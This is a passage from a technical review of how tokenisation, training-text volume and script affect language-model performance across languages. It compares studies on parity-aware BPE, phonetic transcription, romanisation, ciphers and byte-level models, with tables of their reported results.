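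*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effects of several causes at once. The researchers used school arithmetic problems because the answers don't depend on the language. Native speakers translated 100 problem templates with help from language models, and a program filled in different names and numbers to make 20 versions of each. The 15 languages include Hindi, Marathi and Japanese, but not Greek or Thai. The researchers tested 48 models, counting a model with step-by-step reasoning on and off as two, and excluded two faulty ones from the main analysis.

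They measured the amount of text in a language by the number of pages in that language in Common Crawl, a large public web collection. They measured grammatical distance by comparing 103 features, such as word order and case endings, with English. They then used a statistical model to estimate how the odds of a correct answer changed with each factor. The last column of the table shows how a typical difference in each factor (one standard deviation) would affect a model that otherwise solved half the problems.

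| Factor | A typical difference | Coefficient | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 3.6 times as many parameters | 1.77 | 85% |
| Text in the language | 7.3 times as many web pages | 0.77 | 68% |
| Grammatical distance from English | 0.14 on a distance scale | −0.25 | 44% |
| Relative fertility | 0.47 more tokens per word | −0.04 | 49% |

Relative fertility is the number of tokens a model uses per word in a language, minus the average across models for that language. If the models average 3 tokens per Hindi word and one uses 2, its relative fertility in Hindi is −1. The effect of relative fertility was not significant, and the margin of error runs from about 47% to just over 50% in the last column. Among the tokenisers tested, then, using somewhat fewer tokens per word than other models in the same language brought little or no benefit in arithmetic.

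A disadvantage that all the tokenisers share would not show up in that figure. If they all split Hindi words into more tokens than English words, the harm could be attributed to grammatical distance instead, because the typical number of tokens per word correlates at 0.8 with distance. Enevoldsen and colleagues warn about this. The amount of text could also owe part of its apparent effect to tokenisation, since languages with little text get few vocabulary entries. The models come from only nine families, and members of a family often share a tokeniser, so the analysis covers far fewer tokenisers than models.

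When the researchers added script as a factor, its coefficient was −0.03 and not significant. They conclude that script does not explain the effect of distance. That may be right, but the p-value of 0.90 implies a margin of error of roughly 0.5 in either direction. Script could therefore change the share of problems a model solves from 50% to anywhere between about 38% and 62%, so the result does not rule out a sizeable effect.

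The evidence that training text contributes to the gap is much stronger than the evidence for tokenisation. A model with 32 billion parameters is estimated to do about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning both narrowed the gap between languages with a lot of training text and those with little, but neither reliably narrowed the gap for languages whose grammar differs from English. The Olmo 2 models, trained mostly on English, scored on average 41.7 points higher in English than in the other languages. For EuroLLM, whose training text was about half English, the difference was 7.0 points. The two families also differ in other ways, so training text may not explain the whole contrast.

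The effect of text also grew over the steps of a solution, from 0.32 for picking out the right numbers in the question to 0.45 for the intermediate calculations and 0.77 for the final answer. Models fell further behind as they worked, whereas most of the loss should have appeared at the first step if fragmented words only made the question harder to read. The later losses may have arisen because models also had to write their reasoning in the language, or because early mistakes carried over.

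Part of the measured gap comes from the answer format. The instructions asked for the final number in a particular kind of box, and the program marked an answer wrong if it could not read it. Models used the box in 94.5% of German answers but only 77.1% of Marathi ones. Some of the Marathi answers without the box may have been correct, in which case the models' weakness was in following the format rather than in arithmetic.

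### What each design can separate

These studies have conflicting results partly because they address different questions. The table lists what each design can establish and the main alternative explanation it can't rule out.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with token counts across languages (Chiu) | Whether fragmented languages tend to score lower | Whether scarce text causes both |
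| Give each language the same amount of content (Arnett and Bergen, *Apples to Apples?*) | Whether a gap remains without a shortage of text | Whether grammar or tokenisation causes what remains |
| Train models with different tokenisers (Altıntaş and colleagues) | What replacing a tokeniser does | Whether the effect is the same in larger models and other languages |
| Change the cuts in a trained model (Ghosh and Jyothi) | How much the model depends on its usual cuts | Whether those usual cuts do harm |
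| Write the same text in another spelling (Dixit and Dixit) | How much the token count depends on spelling | Whether the model has simply seen less of that spelling |
| Estimate several factors together (Enevoldsen and colleagues) | Which factors best predict scores | What happens if a developer changes one of them |

None of these designs varies the tokeniser and the amount of text separately in the same language. For Thai, that would take at least four models, trained on either 5 or 50 billion words, with a tokeniser that splits text into either small or large pieces. If the small pieces did much more harm with 5 billion words than with 50 billion, more text would make up for much of the damage from tokenisation. If they did equal harm with both, developers would have to change the tokeniser.

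## What happens when the tokeniser or the script is changed

Correcting a splitting rule helps Hindi, and adding Greek words to the vocabulary, as in Krikri, helps Greek. Five other repairs are meant to work for many scripts at once. Two change the vocabulary, two rewrite the text in a shared alphabet before tokenisation, and one drops the vocabulary and gives the model single bytes. Most of them changed token counts far more than they changed task scores.

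| Change | Token counts | Task scores | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new token per missing character | Lower in scripts with many missing characters | Not tested | The model may write worse |
| BPE merges balanced between languages | Nearly equal across languages | No clear change | More tokens for languages that BPE favoured |
| Phonetic transcription | Lower in most non-Latin scripts | No clear change on average | More tokens for English and a few others |
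| Latin letters, languages in the training text | Slightly lower | Level in Hindi, worse in Japanese and Chinese | Words that sound alike merge |
| Latin letters, languages not in the training text | Mostly lower | Better | Little change in the other languages |
| Single bytes | Three to five times higher | Better at spelling, worse on a Chinese exam | Much slower |

### A token for every missing character

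*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) tests a way to reduce token counts without retraining the model. Llama 3's tokeniser uses 5.85 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English, and 15.13 times as many for Shan, partly because it splits each character missing from its vocabulary into two or three tokens. Churchill and Skiena added one token for each missing character to Llama 3.2 1B and left the rest of the model unchanged.

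Each new token needs a vector that affects the model much as the old pieces did. Churchill and Skiena averaged the vectors of those pieces, as Krikri's developers had done. They also tried methods of running the pieces partway through the network and then searching for a single input vector that leads to a similar result, but none of these beat plain averaging overall.

The same FLORES-200 sentences were run through the model with the old and new tokens, and the resulting sentence vectors were compared by cosine similarity. With plain averaging, the similarity was 0.98 for traditional Chinese, 0.87 for Hindi, 0.76 for Shan, 0.72 for Bengali and 0.62 for Amharic. Averaging may work worse in Bengali because its letters share their first byte and usually their second, so their averages are hard to tell apart. Averaging also loses the order of the pieces, as it does with static embeddings.

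These similarities don't show how well the model would answer questions. Churchill and Skiena warn that even a similarity of 0.999 means nothing in isolation, and they report neither task scores nor the new token counts. The possible saving in tokens is limited because a three-byte character takes at most three. Shan's premium could fall from 15.13 to about 5 at best.

English input stays the same because it never uses the new tokens. Writing with the new tokens is riskier than reading them, because the model may split the probability of a Bengali letter between the new token and the old first fragment, and a wrong token could then become the most probable. One solution Churchill and Skiena suggest is to use the new tokens only for reading.

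### Balancing the merges between languages

A developer training a new tokeniser can change the rule for choosing BPE merges. In *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025) count the tokens in a small set of parallel sentences before each merge, find the language that needs the most tokens per sentence, and merge the most frequent pair in that language's text.

Suppose the average sentence takes 40 tokens in English, 55 in Greek and 70 in Thai. The next merges come from the Thai text until its average drops below 55, and after that they alternate between Greek and Thai. Ordinary BPE would usually merge English pairs instead.

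The method can get stuck on one language, because no merge can cross a cut made by the splitting rule. If a letters-only rule has cut Thai at its vowel signs, Thai may remain the worst language however many merges it receives. One variant therefore skips any language that has received more than twice an equal share of the last 100 merges. Another variant, the hybrid, makes the first half of the merges in the ordinary way.

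Foroutan and colleagues compared tokenisers with 128,000 entries on 30 languages.

| | Ordinary BPE | Parity-aware | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient (0 = equal token counts) | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| Tokens per word | 3.99 | 4.08 | 4.06 |
| Tokens per sentence, all languages | 36.4 | 36.2 | 36.0 |

The average sentence stayed about the same length in tokens, so the languages that BPE had favoured must have lost roughly what the others gained. Ordinary BPE already treated languages fairly equally here, because the training sample gave extra weight to languages with less text. In Meister's comparison, a BPE tokeniser trained only on English had a Gini coefficient of 0.269.

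They then trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using ordinary and hybrid tokenisers. The table shows the average accuracy in five of the 22 languages tested.

| Language | Guessing | Ordinary BPE | Hybrid | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 37.50 | 41.95 | 42.55 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 30.62 | 33.92 | 33.92 | 2.2 |
| Japanese | 34.00 | 37.43 | 37.45 | 2.4 |
| Thai | 37.50 | 40.76 | 40.96 | 1.6 |
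| English | 35.50 | 43.04 | 44.15 | 1.8 |

Scores rose in 14 languages, fell in six and stayed the same in two, and almost every difference is within the standard error. Foroutan and colleagues treat the test as a check for harm and find no sign of any. But the models score only a few points above guessing in most languages, so the test could easily miss a modest benefit or loss. In Meister's later experiment, text prediction was slightly worse with a parity-aware tokeniser.

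### One phonetic alphabet for every language

The International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) represents the sounds of all languages with about 200 characters, most of which take one or two bytes. In *Phonemes to the Rescue*, Miletić, Kallini and Shutova (2026) used pronunciation software to convert text into IPA, then trained SentencePiece tokenisers on the result. They compared these with tokenisers trained on the original spelling, in 32 matched pairs with different settings. They trained the tokenisers on 18 languages and tested them on 24.

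With 300,000 vocabulary entries, the average premium over English was 3.30 for ordinary spelling and 1.72 for IPA. Part of that drop occurs because English needs slightly more tokens in IPA. Greek, Thai, Japanese, Lao, Hebrew, Burmese and Amharic improved on every tokenisation measure calculated for individual languages. English, German, French, Spanish, Polish and Russian got slightly worse on most of these measures.

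The Greek result exaggerates the improvement a developer could expect, because Greek was not in the tokenisers' training text. The ordinary tokenisers therefore had little or no Greek vocabulary, while the IPA tokenisers had already learned most of the same sounds from other languages. A tokeniser trained on some Greek would leave less room for improvement. The Japanese result is uncertain because Miletić and colleagues considered only the two syllabic scripts. Their software had limited support for characters of Chinese origin.

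They also trained four small models with 240 million parameters each and tested them on recognising paraphrases and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy was about the same with IPA as with ordinary spelling. Greek did better with IPA, while Thai and Chinese did slightly worse, possibly because the software often got their pronunciation wrong. Its error rate, counting similar sounds as partly correct, was 21.8% for Thai and 26.5% for Chinese, compared with 5.2% for Hindi. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

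Even a perfect transcription loses distinctions that spelling preserves. The Greek words τύχη ("luck"), τείχη ("city walls") and τοίχοι ("walls of a building") all sound the same, roughly *tíhi*, so a reader of the transcription has to work out from context which one is meant.

A model trained only on IPA writes only IPA. Miletić and colleagues know of no public tool that turns IPA back into ordinary spelling across many languages. The method is therefore easier to use for search or classification than for a chatbot.

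### Hindi and Japanese in Latin letters

Romanising text, or rewriting it in Latin letters, may also lose information. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (Ebing, Keller and Glavaš, 2026) trained separate BERT-style models on original and romanised text in six languages. Within each language, all the models were trained on the same documents with the same amount of computation.

Two programs romanised the text: URoman, which produces plain letters without accents, and UConv, which keeps accents and tone marks. The table gives average scores over five tasks (four for Japanese), including finding names and classifying topics. Scores typically varied by about a point between runs.

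| Language | Original script | URoman | UConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Russian | 81.8 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
| Chinese | 78.4 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Japanese | 74.9 | 71.7 | 73.6 |

Romanising Hindi loses almost nothing because its letters and signs stand for sounds. The sixth language, Vietnamese, already uses the Latin alphabet, and its score barely changed when URoman removed its tone marks.

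Characters of Chinese origin can distinguish words that sound alike. In Japanese, 科学 ("science") and 化学 ("chemistry") are both pronounced *kagaku*. The loss was largest in the task of finding names, where the Japanese score fell from 65.9 to 59.7 with URoman. The text in that task is often very short, so the model has little context for telling such words apart.

In the Japanese experiment, however, both programs gave the characters of Chinese origin their Chinese readings instead of their Japanese ones, so 人 ("person", *hito* in Japanese) became *ren*. The Chinese readings keep "science" (*kexue*) and "chemistry" (*huaxue*) distinct, but a program with the correct Japanese readings would write both as *kagaku*. The loss from romanising Japanese properly could therefore be larger than the table shows.

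The reported savings were 7.0% of tokens in Arabic and 5.7% in Vietnamese. They were small because each tokeniser already had about 50,000 entries for a single language.

Ebing and colleagues also trained models on all six languages together to test whether sharing an alphabet makes languages interfere with one another. They found no evidence of interference, although the loss from romanisation was larger than in the single-language models for both Japanese (2.7 points instead of 1.3) and Hindi (1.1 instead of 0.3). These differences are close to the variation between runs, so a small amount of interference remains possible.

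### Testing romanisation with a cipher

Romanisation gives languages common letters, but it also makes related or borrowed words look alike. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, separated the two effects with a cipher. They romanised each language, then shifted every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places that differed between languages. With a shift of four, "apple" becomes "ettpi". The text still uses Latin letters, but a word that two languages share no longer looks the same in both.

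The researchers trained 16 models, one for each combination of four groups of languages and four ways of writing them. They then trained each model further on specific tasks in up to 28 languages, many of which were not in its original training text. The table shows how well the models first trained on eight European languages in the Latin alphabet found names in text.

| | Original script | Cipher | IPA | Romanised |
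|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 47.62 | 64.77 | 66.37 | 66.22 |
| Hindi | 73.95 | 78.61 | 80.43 | 82.25 |
| All 20 new languages | 66.11 | 68.24 | 68.01 | 72.67 |
| The eight original languages | 84.66 | 81.73 | 80.85 | 83.95 |

Romanisation raised the Thai score by 18.6 points, and the cipher alone raised it by 17.2, so nearly all the improvement came from using letters the model knew rather than from shared words or sounds. In Hindi, romanisation scored 3.6 points higher than the cipher, so shared words and sounds probably helped.

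Much of this benefit might disappear with a current tokeniser such as byte-level BPE, which never discards characters. The tokenisers in this experiment replaced unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" token, so the Thai model could not distinguish many of the words in its input.

Tokens per word correlated only weakly with the scores (rank correlation −0.16). The share of the vocabulary that a language's text used was a better predictor (0.42). Jung and colleagues argue that romanisation works because it lets a new language reuse longer tokens the model has already learned. For languages already in the training text, romanisation brought no clear improvement, which agrees with the results for Hindi, Arabic and Russian above.

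### Why bytes are not equal either

A model that reads single bytes needs a vocabulary of only 256 entries and a few special symbols, so no language can have too few words in it. But the length of a text then depends on UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Thai character. Miletić and colleagues counted the bytes in an average FLORES+ sentence, both in ordinary spelling and in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA).

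| Language | Bytes, ordinary spelling | Relative to English | Bytes, IPA | Relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 128 | 1.00 | 161 | 1.00 |
| Japanese | 162 | 1.27 | 155 | 0.96 |
| Greek | 278 | 2.17 | 153 | 0.95 |
| Hindi | 328 | 2.56 | 219 | 1.36 |
| Thai | 354 | 2.77 | 218 | 1.35 |
| Burmese | 452 | 3.53 | 251 | 1.56 |

With GPT-4o's tokeniser, Hindi and Thai need only about 1.6 and 1.8 times as many tokens as English, and using bytes instead would widen that gap. Transcribing text into the International Phonetic Alphabet makes the lengths more equal, partly by making English longer.

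Ordinary models already process text in some languages largely byte by byte. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) found that all three tokenisers it examined encode most Lao, Khmer, Burmese, Armenian and Amharic characters this way.

### Converting a finished model to bytes

*One Byte, One Token* describes converting Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, by cutting its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 and then continuing its training for about 179 hours on eight processors. More than half of the text that counted towards this training came from Wikipedia, and the original model generated most of the rest. The table compares the original and converted models when they answer without step-by-step reasoning.

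| Test | Original | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| Following instructions | 81.9 | 76.2 |
| Chinese exam questions | 88.1 | 83.4 |
| Editing English letters and words | 75.2 | 84.0 |
| Editing Chinese characters and words | 81.6 | 93.9 |
| Choosing a Chinese character with the same sound | 96.5 | 57.5 |

The byte model is better than the original model at inserting and swapping characters because it receives the spelling directly, but it is much worse at comparing how characters sound. The original model could associate a pronunciation with the token for a whole character, while the byte model has to connect it to a sequence of three bytes. The developers conclude that the byte model still lacked much of this knowledge.

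English text prediction returned to its original level within 100 training steps, but Chinese took far longer. It started at 3.02 bits per byte and was still at 0.90 after the first of two training stages, compared with 0.78 for the original model. It overtook the original only in the second stage. With the original tokeniser, 99.4% of Chinese characters never reached the model as single bytes, so the model had to learn their byte sequences almost from scratch. Other scripts with their own tokens would presumably need similar training.

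The byte model writes about a quarter as many Chinese characters per second and takes 6.5 times as long to read a Chinese text of 64,000 bytes. Adding a component that predicts several bytes ahead made writing up to 3.3 times faster, because the last bytes of a Chinese character are nearly certain once the first is known. This component needed more memory than was available on the single graphics card used for the main comparison.

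### Models that choose their own boundaries

Another design groups bytes into "patches", so the largest part of the network runs once per patch instead of once per byte. In the Byte Latent Transformer (2024), a small model predicts each next byte, and a new patch begins wherever that prediction is very uncertain. *One Byte, One Token* also describes Bolmo, a patch-based model made by converting the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with about 49 billion tokens of training.

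Patches could in principle absorb the extra bytes of Thai, since the first two bytes of a Thai character are easy to predict. But the third byte, which usually identifies the character, is much harder to predict, so a rule that starts new patches at unpredictable bytes could split a character. Foroutan and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied whether such methods treat languages equally. MAGNET, a design from 2024, trains a separate boundary predictor for each script, aiming to divide text in all scripts equally finely.

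Changing the encoding is another option. *The Right Byte First* (2026) proposes UTF-16 for models that predict their own boundaries. UTF-16 uses two bytes for almost every character in everyday use, including English letters. In UTF-16, the phrase "write in Japanese" takes 34 bytes in English, 12 in Japanese and 40 in Thai. The Thai phrase is 1.2 times as long as the English one, down from 3.5 times under UTF-8, mostly because the English phrase doubles in length. The Japanese phrase is about a third as long as the English one.
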